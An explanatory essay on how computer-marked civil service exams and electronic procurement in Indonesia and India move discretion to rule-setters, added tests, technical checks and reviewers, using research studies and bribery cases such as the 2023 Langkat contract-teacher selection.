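# How human oversight can bring back the discretion that automation was adopted to remove

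## What automation took away from officials and what it left them

Governments use civil service exams to choose whom to employ and public tenders to choose whom to buy from. Both have a long history of corruption, because a secure salary or a road contract is worth a great deal and a single official could often hand it over. From the 2000s onwards, a number of governments moved to marking exams by machine and collecting bids online, to stop officials from giving jobs and contracts to relatives, allies and people who paid. But somebody still sets the pass mark, maintains the database, decides which cases skip the procedure and hears complaints, and anyone in those positions can be bribed or threatened. Governments and companies now also appoint people to oversee artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and those people can be bribed or threatened in the same way.

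### An applicant and a bidder

In the early 2000s, applicants for government jobs in Indonesia sat a paper exam in large stadiums with thousands of others, and administrators handled the scores before the final results came out. *Failing the Test* (Kuipers, 2023) reports that complaints of manipulated scores were widespread, and cites an earlier study in which applicants often paid administrators to raise their marks. In 2018–2019 the government rolled out a computer-assisted test across the country. The computer grades it and candidates learn their score as soon as they finish, so administrators have no time to raise it in exchange for money.

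Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues (2016), in *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?*, collected contractors' complaints about paper tenders for rural roads in India. The contractors described intimidation, firms being barred from handing in their documents, and bids being altered, opened early or lost on purpose. Officials could also exclude firms less openly through the technical check, which they ran themselves. The contract went to the lowest bidder among the firms that passed.

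Lewis-Faupel and colleagues drew a random sample of 188 road contracts that the state of Uttar Pradesh tendered on paper between 2001 and 2005. Only one firm bid on 155 of them. In 24 of the other 33, officials disqualified every bidder but one, so firms competed on price, as the rules intended, in only nine. These figures alone don't prove wrongdoing, because some firms really do lack the machinery to build a road. But an honest check should sometimes disqualify one firm of three and leave two. Ten tenders in the sample had three or more bidders and at least one disqualification, and in all ten exactly one firm remained.

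An earlier version of the study, *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues, 2014), mentions that officials in Indonesia could reportedly get the same result at an earlier stage by withholding the documents a firm needed to prepare its bid. Electronic tendering prevents several of these moves. The Indian platforms still require a technical check, but they hide firms' names and prices from officials until it is over.

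### Discretion, patronage and capture

An official who changes a score or loses a bid breaks the rules, but one who disqualifies a firm for inadequate equipment may not, because officials must judge what is adequate under the rules. This power to choose between outcomes that the rules leave open is called discretion. The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis defined it in 1969 as an officer's freedom "to make a choice among possible courses of action and inaction", a phrase that Goldsmith and Yang (2025) take up in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*. Because the definition includes inaction, it also covers an official who leaves an application unprocessed.

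Rules leave outcomes open because the people who write them cannot foresee every case. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Dutch student grants office worked before it had computers. Grants went to gifted students who lacked money, but some parents were small shopkeepers without proper accounts, so an official had to estimate what they earned. A more detailed law would still have needed somebody to make that estimate. The same freedom allowed arbitrary decisions, even without bribery. Officials could give a young woman less than a young man because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

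Supporters of discretion in hiring argue that a politician or manager who can choose freely may spot motivation or ability that exams miss. Others argue that free choice produces patronage, which means giving public jobs or contracts in return for loyalty, kinship or political support. In a VoxEU summary of their work on Brazil, the economists Colonnelli, Prem and Teso describe how they tested the two views. They followed about two million local politicians and campaign donors through employment records from 1997 to 2014 and compared the winning and losing sides of very close municipal elections. Before the vote, both sides held public jobs at similar rates. Afterwards, politicians on the winning side were 12.4 percentage points more likely to have one than politicians on the losing side, and the gap for donors was 6.7 points.

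In the Brazilian data, connections helped the least competent supporters most, and the advantage grew with the money or votes that a supporter had brought in. A mayor looking for hidden talent would presumably have picked the abler supporters. Colonnelli, Prem and Teso acknowledge that hand-picked staff might work harder once hired, but they cannot tell from their data whether this is so. Still, it is hard to interpret the findings as evidence that politicians use discretion in hiring well, even in a country with one of the more professional civil services in Latin America.

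Discretion encourages bribery for a related reason. When the rules leave a result open, a corrupt official can sell a favourable judgement and the file still looks regular, whereas changing a result that the rules fix requires a falsification that an auditor could find, such as a score that does not match the answer sheet. There is usually demand for such favours. Indonesia's 2018–2019 recruitment, for example, drew 3.6 million applicants for about 180,000 vacancies, or twenty for each job.

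The size of the bribes is much harder to establish. In a 2009 World Bank survey cited by Lewis-Faupel and colleagues, 38.1% of the Indonesian firms that had recently sought a government contract indicated that firms like theirs made payments or gifts to get one, worth 1.8% of the contract on average. A year later, Indonesia Procurement Watch surveyed 792 construction, consulting and supply firms, and more than 95% put the typical bribe above 10% of the contract. The two surveys sampled different firms, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on any single figure for bribery.

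The usual remedy is to appoint an overseer, meaning anyone with the power to check, correct, stop or report on a system or its users. The overseer can then sell the use of that power too. An overseer is captured when it comes to serve the people it oversees, or a third party, instead of the public. This can happen through collusion, in which the overseer and the overseen secretly agree to misreport and share the gain. It can also happen without money, when someone threatens the overseer with dismissal, lost business or violence if it acts honestly.

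### Where the discretion went

The Dutch grants office acquired its first computers in the mid-1960s. Initially they stored data and printed the officials' decisions. By the early 1980s the computers proposed the decision, and the official did little more than accept or reject it. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the students' forms and the computer decided. A person reviewed a case only if the student filed an objection.

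Bovens and Zouridis note that somebody had to turn the law into software, and the law was vague in places. Programmers and legal staff chose definitions, and each choice then applied to every student in the country. One such choice was their version of the travel-expense rules, which an administrative court later refused to accept. Bovens and Zouridis therefore call the designers "the new equivalents of the former street-level bureaucrats", the front-line officials who used to deal with citizens in person. This shift means that corruption can affect more cases, because a bribed designer can tilt thousands of decisions at once, while a bribed clerk can sell only one grant at a time. But bribing a designer is a less precise way to obtain a favour, since a general rule benefits a category of people and a briber usually wants to benefit one person.

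Later research bears out only part of this. A follow-up paper, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), reports that computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014, and that software developers had gained freedom since 2000. Developers at the agency that collects traffic fines were devising their own changes to the system and proposing them to management. But the paper also cites studies in which front-line staff kept some of their power. Inspectors under computerised enforcement found ways to protect their room for judgement. In complex areas of law, staff who enter the facts of a case can steer the result by how they enter them. One pair of researchers concluded that the computer had hidden the discretion of front-line staff, not moved it elsewhere.

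The original claim is also limited to what Bovens and Zouridis call decision factories, agencies that process thousands of similar cases under "if this, then that" rules. An exam with millions of candidates fits this description well, but procurement fits it less well because each contract needs its own specification, and the official who writes it has to make new choices.

Goldsmith and Yang extend the argument to AI. They argue that AI redistributes discretion "across institutional levels" (front-line staff, managers and central offices) rather than simply restricting it or adding to it. The machine handles routine cases, while caseworkers keep the hard ones. Managers gain discretion because software can compare every decision with the protocol and flag deviations, and employees with technical training gain it at the expense of those without. Some discretion also becomes harder to see,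 as when legal professionals who dislike an algorithm's supervision obscure the data or deliberately work slowly. The paper is conceptual and includes no measurements of these effects.

One of its examples is SALER, a program that the regional government of Valencia in Spain uses to detect irregularities in procurement. Civil servants are free to disregard its alerts. This is sensible because an alert can be mistaken, but it also means that a firm that has triggered an alert can gain financially if an official disregards it.

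### Five powers that stay with people

After a procedure goes onto a computer, people keep five powers over its results.

1. Writing the rules and criteria. Somebody decides what the exam tests, where the pass mark lies and which qualifications a bidder must show. A requirement that only one firm can meet settles a tender before it opens.

2. Administering the system. A system administrator is a person who can change the settings, data or access rights of the system itself. Albania offers a current case, so far only an allegation, of suspicion falling on the people in charge of such systems. Its National Agency for the Information Society built Diella, an AI avatar that the prime minister elevated to the cabinet in 2025 and wants to use in evaluating tenders. Prosecutors have since charged the agency's director and deputy director with violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal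 organisation, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. There are no indictments yet, and Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders.

3. Granting exceptions. An exception route is a lawful way to take a case out of the automated procedure, such as a direct award without a tender. Exceptions are much older than computers. When the Pendleton Act of 1883 brought in exams for some jobs in the largest US customs districts, the reform encouraged hiring into the positions that it exempted, as *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* found from newly digitised records. In Indonesia, Pierskalla and Sacks (2019), in *Personnel Politics*, link elections to a rise in the discretionary hiring of contract teachers. Where corruption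 follows the same path, from a controlled step to a less controlled one, the term for it is displacement.

4. Overriding single results. An override is a human decision that replaces the system's result in one case. The Dutch grants officer of the early 1980s, who could still reject what the computer proposed, had this power and little else.

5. Reviewing complaints. A review layer is a body or stage that can confirm or change a result after the system has produced it. At the Dutch grants office, the department for objections and appeals was the last place where officials still judged individual cases. Review often depends on somebody complaining, which gives a corrupt party another target. Albanian prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was the victim of a kidnapping and death threats in 2025, meant to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders.

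These powers differ in how many cases they affect and in how visible their use is. Every losing bidder can read a published criterion and object to it. A changed database entry may appear only in a log, which the person who made the change may control. Overrides and exceptions fall between these two in visibility. They are usually recorded, but outsiders cannot check the stated reasons.

### A correction or a favour

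Suppose a candidate fails a computer-marked exam by two points and an official changes the result to a pass. The official may have corrected a mistake in the answer key or taken a bribe from the candidate's uncle. In either case, the file shows a fail, a pass, a signature and the words "marking error". A refusal to change a result is just as ambiguous, because a rival can bribe an official to leave a real mistake alone. Counting the overrides doesn't help much either, because one would expect a low number both from an accurate system and from officials too frightened to correct a bad one.

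Abolishing the override would end the trade in favours at that step but leave every error of the system in place. Bovens and Zouridis knew about the sewing and the car, but still recommended hardship clauses so that citizens could point to circumstances the software did not cover. A hardship clause gives an official back some of the discretion that automation removed. Whether that is wise depends on who receives the discretion, who can influence that person, and what somebody else can check afterwards.

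Complaints from people who lost out are weak evidence of which kind of override took place. Kuipers surveyed Indonesian applicants about sixteen months after their results and compared those who had just failed the computer-graded test with those who had just passed, all within one percentage point of the threshold. Although both groups had sat the same exam under the same procedure, those who failed were more likely to believe that the recruitment was corrupt.

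## Computer-based civil service exams and the stages around them

Indonesia's Computer Assisted Test (CAT) marks answers without human help, but officials still make several decisions that affect who gets a civil service post. They choose which posts to open and who may sit the test. Some agencies also interview candidates or watch them do a practical task. Afterwards, officials hear objections and sign the appointments. *Pengadaan Pegawai Aparatur Sipil Negara* (2024), a regulation from the civil service ministry, Kementerian PANRB, sets the rules for the 2024 intake.

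The regulation splits the work between a national selection committee and a committee in each hiring agency. The minister appoints the national committee, which is chaired by the head of the National Civil Service Agency (BKN), the body that runs the CAT. The hiring agency's appointing authority sets up the agency's committee and signs the appointments at the end. This authority is the minister in a ministry and, in a local government, normally the elected regent or mayor, who may have supporters to reward.

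### From vacancy to appointment

Agencies propose the number and type of posts they need, and the minister for the civil service decides. Each agency then advertises its vacancies for at least 15 days. The appointing authority can add requirements to the standard ones on age, education and criminal record, so a local government could write requirements that favor one applicant. But the requirements are public, and that applicant still has to do well on a national test.

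In the next stage, eligibility screening, people make all the judgments. The agency's committee compares each applicant's documents with the requirements and publishes the names of those who passed. Rejected applicants have three calendar days to object online. The same committee considers the objection and may accept it if the mistake was not the applicant's own.

A corrupt screener cannot raise anyone's score at this stage but can remove strong rivals. A wrongly rejected applicant cannot try elsewhere that year, because each person may apply for only one post at one agency in a budget year. *Memasuki Tahap Akhir Seleksi CASN TA 2024, Ombudsman RI* (Wati, 2025) reports comments by Robert Na Endi Jaweng, a member of Indonesia's Ombudsman, the public body that investigates complaints about officials. Jaweng said that disputes over whether a degree matches a post keep recurring, and that committees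 are sometimes at fault for checking documents inadequately. His complaint is about competence rather than bribery, but a dishonest screener could pass off a deliberate rejection as carelessness.

Everyone who passes the screening sits the basic test, which covers civic knowledge, general intelligence and personal characteristics. In the first two parts, a correct answer earns five points and a wrong answer earns none, according to Kementerian PANRB's *Mekanisme Pengadaan CPNS TA 2024* (2024). In the third part, every answer earns between one and five points. The score appears on the candidate's monitor, and the regulation requires both BKN and the agency to ensure that the published result matches it. Candidates can therefore check the published result against the score they saw. An official who wanted to sell a higher score would have to interfere before the candidate saw it or obtain the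 questions in advance.

The agency's committee formally decides who passed, but the rules leave it almost no discretion. The highest scorers above a national minimum go on to the next stage, up to three for each vacancy. If candidates tie for the last place, the committee compares their scores on the personal characteristics part, then on intelligence, then on civic knowledge. If they are still tied, all of them go through.

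The field stage tests knowledge of the particular job. It always includes a second computer test, with questions from the agency responsible for the profession. The hiring agency may add other tests, such as a psychological test, a foreign language test, a fitness test, a work trial or an interview. Central agencies may add up to three if the minister approves. Local agencies may add only one, for highly technical or specialised posts, and it may not be an interview. For the 2024 intake, Sekretariat Kabinet's *Pengumuman Jadwal SKB Non CAT* (2024) schedules a psychological test, a work trial and an interview, and calls for a portfolio from applicants for computing posts.

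An agency that wants to add tests must write a guide setting out what each test assesses, how much it counts, how qualified the examiners are and whether a poor result eliminates a candidate. The minister must receive the guide at least ten days before the agency advertises the vacancies. Nobody knows the computer scores at that point, so officials cannot choose the weights to help a particular candidate who has done badly.

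The chair of the agency's committee is responsible for the marks in the added tests and sends them to the chair of the national committee, who combines them with the computer scores. The appointing authority then publishes the result, and candidates have three days to object. The agency's committee again hears the objections. It can reject an objection alone, but it needs the national chair's approval to accept one and change the result. Someone who wants to buy a change therefore needs both the committee and the national chair to approve it, while a candidate who passed because of an error needs to bribe only the committee to reject any objection.

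The appointing authority appoints the successful candidates after BKN gives technical approval and issues each a staff number. If someone withdraws or dies, the national chair supplies the next name in the ranking, so the agency cannot pick a replacement. New permanent staff serve up to a year on probation and must pass a training course that they may take only once. Whoever runs the course has some power over them, but by then the agency can no longer replace them with a favourite from outside the ranking.

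Supervision is weakest where officials have the most discretion. The national committee supervises the selection at the national level and can annul an agency's results if the agency broke the guidelines. Within an agency, the internal inspection unit supervises the selection. In a regency, the regent's employees therefore check a selection run by a committee that the regent appointed.

### How many points an interviewer can move

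The basic test counts for 40% of the final score and the field stage for 60%. BKN's *Rekap Hasil Integrasi SKD dan SKB (Rincian) Pengadaan CPNS 2024* (2024) gives the full calculation for candidates who applied to BKN itself. One applicant for a post as a legal analyst scored 437 out of 550 on the basic test, or 79.455 on a scale of 100, which contributed 31.78 points to the final score. The applicant's field stage score of 69 out of 100 contributed another 41.4 points, for a total of 73.18.

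That field stage consisted entirely of a computer test. Where an agency adds an interview, the number of final points that an interviewer controls is

final points = 60 × (interview's share of the field stage) × (change in the interview mark ÷ 100).

The regulation limits interviews to 10% of the field stage. An interviewer who changes a mark from 0 to 100 therefore raises the final score by 6 points, and one who adds a more believable 20 marks raises it by 1.2. All of a central agency's added tests together may count for up to 50% of the field stage, or 30 final points, and a local agency's single added test may count for up to 40%, or 24 points.

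Six points can change who is selected, because candidates near the cut-off have similar scores. The legal analyst posts had 15 candidates for five places. The fifth finished with 68.51 points and the sixth with 66.95, a gap of 1.56. In two smaller lists in the same file, the gaps between the last candidate to pass and the first to fail were 1.4 and 1.3 points.

An added test also reduces the weight of the computer test in the field stage. The fifth candidate had a lower basic score than the sixth but won the place by scoring higher on the field test (68 to 62). The table applies the legal limits to these two candidates. It keeps their real computer scores but supposes that part of the field stage had been something other than the computer test.

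| Added test | Share of field stage | Final points at stake | Sixth candidate's position on the computer parts alone | Lead the sixth would need on the added test (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview at a central agency | 10% | 6 | 1.20 points behind | just over 20 marks |
| Single test at a local agency | 40% | 24 | 0.12 points behind | about half a mark |
| All added tests at a central agency | 50% | 30 | 0.24 points ahead | none |

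With an interview at the legal maximum, an interviewer could have reversed the order by giving one candidate 85 and the other 64. Nobody could prove from the marks alone that this was a favour. At the higher limits, the interviewer's opinion hardly matters for this pair because the choice of weights has already removed the fifth candidate's advantage. Agencies should therefore set the weights before anyone has a score.

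The 10% limit on an added test's weight also has a gap, because an agency may let the test eliminate candidates who do poorly in it. The agency only has to publish this and the criteria with the vacancy. A candidate who fails such a test is out whatever their computer score, so the examiner can shut out a rival or ask an honest candidate for money in return for a pass.

The selection of contract staff, whom the government hires for a fixed term, includes an assessment of integrity and morality. The regulation calls this assessment an interview, but candidates take it on the computer. This removes the interviewer's discretion, though a standard set of questions may reveal little about a person's integrity. The regulation makes an exception for agencies that recruit contract staff for specialist posts outside the national selection. They may use tests and interviews without the CAT if the minister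 approves their method.

In January 2025, as the 2024 selection neared its end, the Ombudsman criticised the tests that do not use the CAT. Wati reports that Jaweng said the government tended to neglect openness and accountability in the field stage, and asked the ministry for a policy on transparency in interviews, psychological tests and health tests. Jaweng also saw signs that outside parties were still interfering in the selection. The statement includes no cases or numbers and does not link the interference to a particular stage, so it cannot show how common the problem is. However, the Ombudsman receives complaints from across the country, and its criticism about openness fits the way these tests work, since candidates see their computer score on the screen but have no record of the interview to check a mark against.

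### An added test in Langkat

The 2023 selection of contract teachers in Langkat, a regency in North Sumatra, led to a bribery trial over an added test. That year, local governments could add their own test to the technical part of the teacher exam. BKN's *Hasil Seleksi PPPK Guru 2023 Tersedia Pada Pengumuman Instansi dan Portal SSCASN* (2023) explains that the added test counted for 30% of the technical score and the computer test for 70%. BKN warned candidates that the technical score they had seen on screen was therefore not final.

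At this weight, a teacher who was ten marks behind another on the technical computer test could catch up by scoring about 23 marks higher on the added test. If the added test had counted for only 10%, the teacher would have needed to score 90 marks higher.

*Lima terdakwa kasus dugaan suap seleksi PPPK Langkat diadili di Pengadilan Tipikor*, from Indonesia's state news agency ANTARA, reports the prosecution's account. According to the indictment, after the ministry decided to give Langkat 800 teaching posts, the head of the regency's education office told a subordinate to find applicants who would pay Rp35 million to Rp70 million each to pass. One head teacher allegedly found 33 applicants between April and December, at an average of Rp50 million (about $3,300) each. The subordinate allegedly kept Rp5 million of each payment, and the head of the office received the rest. A second head teacher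 allegedly brought in other applicants through intermediaries. The figures add up to 45 applicants and about Rp2.2 billion.

Computer scores made it hard to give these applicants what they had paid for. The prosecutors allege that the heads of the education office and the regency's personnel agency then proposed an added test to the acting regent, who agreed, and that the two officials lobbied the central government to accept the change. The prosecutors described the marking as subjective and controlled by the accused, so applicants who had paid could overtake people with higher computer scores.

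If this account is right, the officials started selling places before they had the discretion they needed, and obtained it while the selection was under way. An inspector who had studied only the original design, with its computer test, would have found little to worry about.

The bribery charges are the prosecution's allegations, but a separate investigation by the North Sumatra office of the Ombudsman found faults in the procedure. In April 2024 the office reported that Langkat had requested the added test only on 26 October 2023, after advertising the vacancies, although the rules required approval beforehand (Ombudsman RI, 2024). It also found that the regency's letter to the minister lacked the required guide to the test, and that the regency's committee had not properly explained the test to applicants.

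Both breaches were visible in the regency's own correspondence, without any evidence of bribery. A ministry official who received the letter could have refused the request because of its date alone. The added test went ahead anyway, which suggests that the timing rule protects candidates only if the centre is willing to refuse late requests. The 2024 regulation has since moved the deadline to ten days before the vacancy notice. It also lets added tests count for up to half of the technical score for contract staff, compared with 30% for teachers in 2023.

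The selection also led to a case in the administrative courts. The Medan administrative court ruled in September 2024, and the appeal court upheld that ruling on 9 January 2025 and ordered the losing parties to pay the costs (PTTUN Medan, 2025). The regency's legal office said it would take the case to the Supreme Court (ANTARA, *Pemkab Langkat kasasi atas putusan PT TUN Medan*).

The criminal trial of the five accused opened in March 2025. Later that month the judges dismissed preliminary objections from the heads of the education office and the personnel agency, according to ANTARA's *Hakim Tipikor Medan tolak eksepsi Kadis Pendidikan Langkat ini kasusnya*. Prosecutors later sought 18 months in prison for the former head of the education office, according to VOI's *Former Head Of Langkat Education And Culture Sued 1.5 Years In Prison*.

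Batu Bara and Mandailing Natal, two regencies in the same province as Langkat, also had bribery cases from the 2023 contract selection. A court sentenced five people to a year in prison over the selection in Batu Bara, including the head of the education office and a brother of the former regent, according to ANTARA's *Lima terdakwa suap PPPK Batu Bara divonis satu tahun penjara*. In Mandailing Natal, prosecutors charged six officials over Rp580 million, ANTARA reports. These cases show that people paid for places in a selection centred on a computer test, but they don't show that the bribes worked through an added test. Some of the payments may have had no effect, since an official can take money from a candidate who would have passed anyway and claim the credit.

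The 2023 rules for teachers contained another way around the computer score. According to BKN, applicants with a teaching certificate in the right subject could receive up to the full technical mark if they appeared in the education ministry's database. For these applicants, decisions about who gets a certificate and who is listed in the database could matter more than the exam, though there are good reasons to reward a qualification.

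### What computers do to cheating

None of these cases shows that the computer test itself failed. The alleged scheme in Langkat needed an added test because the accused could not control the computer scores. However, direct measurements of how much the CAT reduced bribery in the civil service are lacking, and the best evidence on computer testing in Indonesia comes from schools.

*Using Technology to Prevent Fraud in High Stakes National School Examinations* (Berkhout and colleagues) studies the national exams that Indonesian pupils take at the end of a stage of schooling. Cheating on the paper version was widespread, and pupils, teachers and local officials all benefited from high marks, so few people had a reason to stop it. The government moved schools to computer-based exams in phases, so the researchers could compare schools that had switched with schools that had not yet switched.

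Scores fell by about 0.4 standard deviations when a school switched to computer-based tests. If scores followed a bell curve, that would take an average school down to about the 34th percentile of the old distribution. The largest falls came in schools where the pattern of answers had already pointed to cheating. Pupils could also have scored lower because they were not used to computers, but that would not explain why scores fell most in those schools.

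These were school exams, not civil service exams. In the schools, computers mainly stopped people from sharing answers before or during the exam, whereas the main complaint about the old civil service exam was that administrators changed scores afterwards. A computer that shows the score at once should prevent this too, but the school study did not test it. The size of the effect may also differ, because a whole school can cheat together, while applicants for a government job compete with one another.

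### Hiring outside the exam

An exam can reduce patronage only in the jobs it covers. In Indonesia, local governments and schools have hired many teachers on contracts, without civil servant status or a national test. Pierskalla and Sacks found that the hiring of contract teachers rose in years with local elections. An election does not increase a school's need for teachers, so the timing suggests a political motive. A contract is also a convenient political favour because a politician can grant it quickly and the teacher depends on the politician's goodwill to renew it.

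Most of Pierskalla and Sacks's data come from before the computer test, so the test cannot have caused the pattern they found by pushing patronage out of the civil service and into the hiring of contract teachers. Their study shows that politicians could already reward supporters with contract teaching jobs before the test was introduced. Finding out whether they did so more afterwards would take data on the same districts before and after the change.

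Favouritism in temporary hiring can also affect the national selection. According to ANTARA's report on the Langkat indictment, the original selection gave priority to temporary teachers with at least three years of service. Such a rule is fair to people who have taught for years on poor terms, but it also means a politician who gives a supporter a temporary post may be giving that person an advantage in a national selection three years later. Even if the computer marked the exam correctly, the outcome of the selection would still partly reflect the earlier favour.

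### India's end to interviews for junior posts

India went further than Indonesia's 10% limit. From January 2016 the central government stopped interviewing applicants for its junior posts, which make up most of its workforce. Prime Minister Narendra Modi had called for the change in 2015 as a measure against corruption, because applicants facing an interview looked for someone influential to recommend them.

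Indian agencies could keep tests of physical fitness and of skills such as typing, but only on a pass-or-fail basis, so the marks no longer count towards the ranking. An examiner can still fail a good candidate, or demand money for a pass, but cannot lift a weak candidate above people with better written scores. In Indonesia, the examiner for an added test that does not eliminate anyone can still move candidates up or down the ranking. The Indian arrangement therefore offers less to an applicant who wants to buy a place, though applicants who refuse to pay are better protected under the Indonesian one.

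There seems to be no study, in India or elsewhere, that measures whether ending interviews reduced corruption. Such a study would be hard to do because bribes for interview marks are secret, and complaints could fall simply because applicants no longer had an interview to complain about. Researchers would also have to check whether corruption had moved to the written exam, since an advance copy of the questions is worth more once that exam decides everything. India's parliament passed a law in 2024 against leaking exam papers and tampering with exam records, which shows that the written exams have not been safe from corruption.

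The case for the ban therefore rests on reasoning about how interviews work, not on measured results. For a clerk or a driver, an interview of a few minutes probably adds little to what a written paper and a skill test show, so the government loses little by dropping it. The case is weaker for senior posts, where listening, explaining and staying calm are a large part of the job. Managers who overrule job tests similarly argue that they can see something the test misses.

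India kept the interview in the exam for its senior civil service. The interview carries 275 of the 2,025 marks that decide the final ranking, or 13.6%, which is more than twice the share of the score that an Indonesian interviewer can change. The officials selected will later hold far more discretion than a clerk.

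## Electronic procurement and the ways around it

Procurement platforms, like computer-based exams, automate only part of the process. They handle the bids, but officials still decide what a road or server must do, which firms are fit to supply it and whether the finished work is good enough.

### The steps of a tender

Platforms differ between countries. The table describes one like those that Indian states use for rural roads, where firms upload their bids and the lowest price wins.

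| Step | What the platform fixes | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Almost nothing | What to buy and which qualifications a bidder needs |
| Choice of procedure | Almost nothing | Whether to hold an open tender, invite selected firms or award the contract directly, within legal limits |
| Publication | Every firm can find the notice and download the documents | How long firms have to prepare a bid |
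| Bidding | Officials cannot refuse a bid, lose it or look at the price early | Firms decide whether to bid and whether to fix prices with their rivals |
| Technical evaluation | Officials see no names or prices until they finish | Which firms have adequate equipment, staff and experience |
| Award | The lowest price among the qualified firms wins | Nothing, unless the rules also give marks for quality |
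| Complaint | Some platforms let firms complain online | Whether the complaint is justified |
| Contract change | Almost nothing | Whether the work is acceptable and whether to pay more for it |

Officials who want a particular firm to win can write the specification to suit it. *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, 2020) describes rigged tenders in the Italian municipality of Santa Maria Capua Vetere. The favoured firms suggested terms, including a particular brand of machinery, and officials wrote them into the calls for tenders. Italy's Supreme Court confirmed the convictions of the officials and business owners in 2007.

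Few cases are this clear. In *The BOC furthers transparency of tenders*, Ukraine's Business Ombudsman Council, which takes up companies' complaints against the state, describes a tender of nearly UAH 50 million for court servers. The buyer required support within six hours of a request and a letter from the original manufacturer guaranteeing it. One IT company complained that no leading manufacturer in Ukraine could offer this. Courts need working servers, so the buyer may have been careful or corrupt, and a platform would publish the same text either way. Buyers have less room to exclude bidders through technical requirements in Indian road tenders, because national guidelines largely fix the design of a rural road.

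Officials can also avoid an open tender. *Anti-corruption in aid-funded procurement* (David-Barrett and Fazekas, 2020) describes buyers who split a purchase into parts that each fall below a legal threshold, or who claim urgency or national security. Electronic tendering can add its own threshold. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues report that three of the Indian states that adopted it kept smaller road contracts on paper.

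After the award, the winner still depends on officials to sign the contract and accept the work. In 2026 Ukrainian prosecutors named a border guard official and the owner of a drone company as suspects in extorting $1 million from the winner of a drone tender, Interfax-Ukraine reports. The suspects allegedly demanded the money to let the contract be signed and performed without trouble.

A firm can also bid low if an official has privately promised to approve extra payments later. It is unclear how far Indian road contracts allow this. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues report that average payments on completed projects exceeded the average contract value by about 46%. But this gap may be inflated, because they define payments for whole packages of roads, which can include several contracts. *Tender competitiveness and project performance in India's PMGSY scheme* (Lehne, Shapiro and Vanden Eynde,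 2019) uses later data on more than 20,000 roads and puts the average final cost at 96% of the agreed cost.

### What changed in India and Indonesia

Lewis-Faupel and colleagues could measure the effects of electronic tendering because governments introduced it at different times. Nine of the 27 Indian states and territories in their data had switched by August 2009, beginning with Andhra Pradesh in 2004. Indonesia's public works ministry started at its Jakarta headquarters in 2004 and extended the system to its 33 provincial offices over the next five years. Indonesian firms could download documents and ask questions online but still had to hand in their final bids on paper.

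The researchers compared how results changed in places that switched with how they changed over the same years in places that had not. A national trend, such as a rise in the price of asphalt, affects both groups and cancels out. The method would mislead if the early adopters had already been improving faster. The researchers tested for this and found that early growth in contract values did not predict when a state or province switched. The test cannot rule out every difference, since Andhra Pradesh was one of India's leaders in technology and may have been improving in other ways.

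Electronic procurement did not noticeably reduce what governments paid. In India it lowered final payments by an estimated 2.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 8.7% to a rise of 3.7%. In Indonesia it lowered contract prices for construction by an estimated 5% or so, which could also be due to chance.

The works did improve in some respects. Retired engineers from other states inspect a random selection of the Indian roads. They rated about 83% of finished roads tendered on paper as satisfactory at the first inspection, and electronic tendering raised that share by 12.3 percentage points. Unfinished roads showed no clear improvement. The researchers suggest that half-built roads are harder to judge, which is plausible, but the result then rests on 1,783 of the 11,350 road packages with inspection data.

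In Indonesia, almost 96% of construction projects tendered on paper finished late. Electronic tendering lowered this share by an estimated 16 percentage points, though the margin of error includes no change. Delays in India stayed the same.

Firms from further away won more contracts. The share of Indian winners from the same district fell by 11 percentage points, from about 58%. In Indonesia, the share of local winners fell by an estimated 23 percentage points for consulting, again with a wide margin of error, and hardly changed for construction. This difference makes sense because it is easier to send an engineer to another island than to move an asphalt plant there.

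Roads could have improved because better firms won the contracts or because the same firms worked harder. To separate the two, the researchers estimated each firm's average quality across its contracts and tested whether winners under electronic tendering had higher averages. Changes in which firms won account for between half and four-fifths of the improvement in the quality of finished roads in India, but only about a third of the reduction in delays in Indonesia.

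These better outsiders were often established firms. In Indonesian consulting, the share of contracts that went to firms that had won one in the first year of the data rose by 41 percentage points. Paper tendering had apparently kept experienced firms out of other provinces, either because they did not hear of tenders in time or because somebody stopped them from bidding. The study's results fit both explanations, and only the second involves corruption. The study measures roads and prices but not bribes, so it is better evidence that electronic tendering improved public works than that it made officials more honest.

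### The technical check after the switch

The number of bids did not rise in either country. In Indonesia, more than twice as many firms registered an interest in construction contracts, but the number that went on to bid did not increase. The reforms kept the technical check and, in the road and construction tenders, the lowest-price rule. That rule can give a firm a reason to use less material to protect its profit.

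Lehne and colleagues examined how officials later used the technical check in 19,453 tenders from six Indian states, almost all of them electronic. Only one firm bid in 44% of the tenders. In another 18%, several firms bid but only one passed the check, so at least 62% of the contracts went to a firm that faced no competition on price. The figure for the paper tenders in Uttar Pradesh was 95%, but that sample covered one state in earlier years, so the difference may not be due to the platform.

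In the later data, Uttar Pradesh had a much smaller share of single-bid tenders than the other states, but its officials rejected far more bids on technical grounds. This is what one would expect if officials had started to disqualify firms they could no longer keep from bidding, but nobody has followed the same offices through the move to electronic procurement to find out.

Lehne and colleagues tested for favouritism. If officials judge each firm on its merits, a firm's chance of passing should not depend on whether a rival passes. But a bid was about 12 percentage points less likely to pass if one other firm had passed. The gap was still 8 points when the researchers compared bids by the same firm in different tenders, so weak firms alone cannot explain it. Differences between strict and lenient officials cannot explain it either, because they would make rival bids pass or fail together.

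Roads for which several firms passed had cost overruns about 4 points lower and were, if anything, slightly less likely to fail inspection, so rejecting more firms does not appear to have produced better roads. This makes it less likely that officials were honestly rejecting adequate firms to make sure that an excellent one won. Lehne and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with corruption, though they have no direct evidence of payments. In earlier work, they found that state politicians, who have no formal role in awarding these contracts, steer them to firms with connections.

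Hiding the bidders' names during the check was supposed to prevent this. But an official who has to assess a firm's experience and current workload may well be able to guess which firm it is, and a firm that has paid a bribe can tell the official which bid is its own.

### The World Bank's 2003 reform

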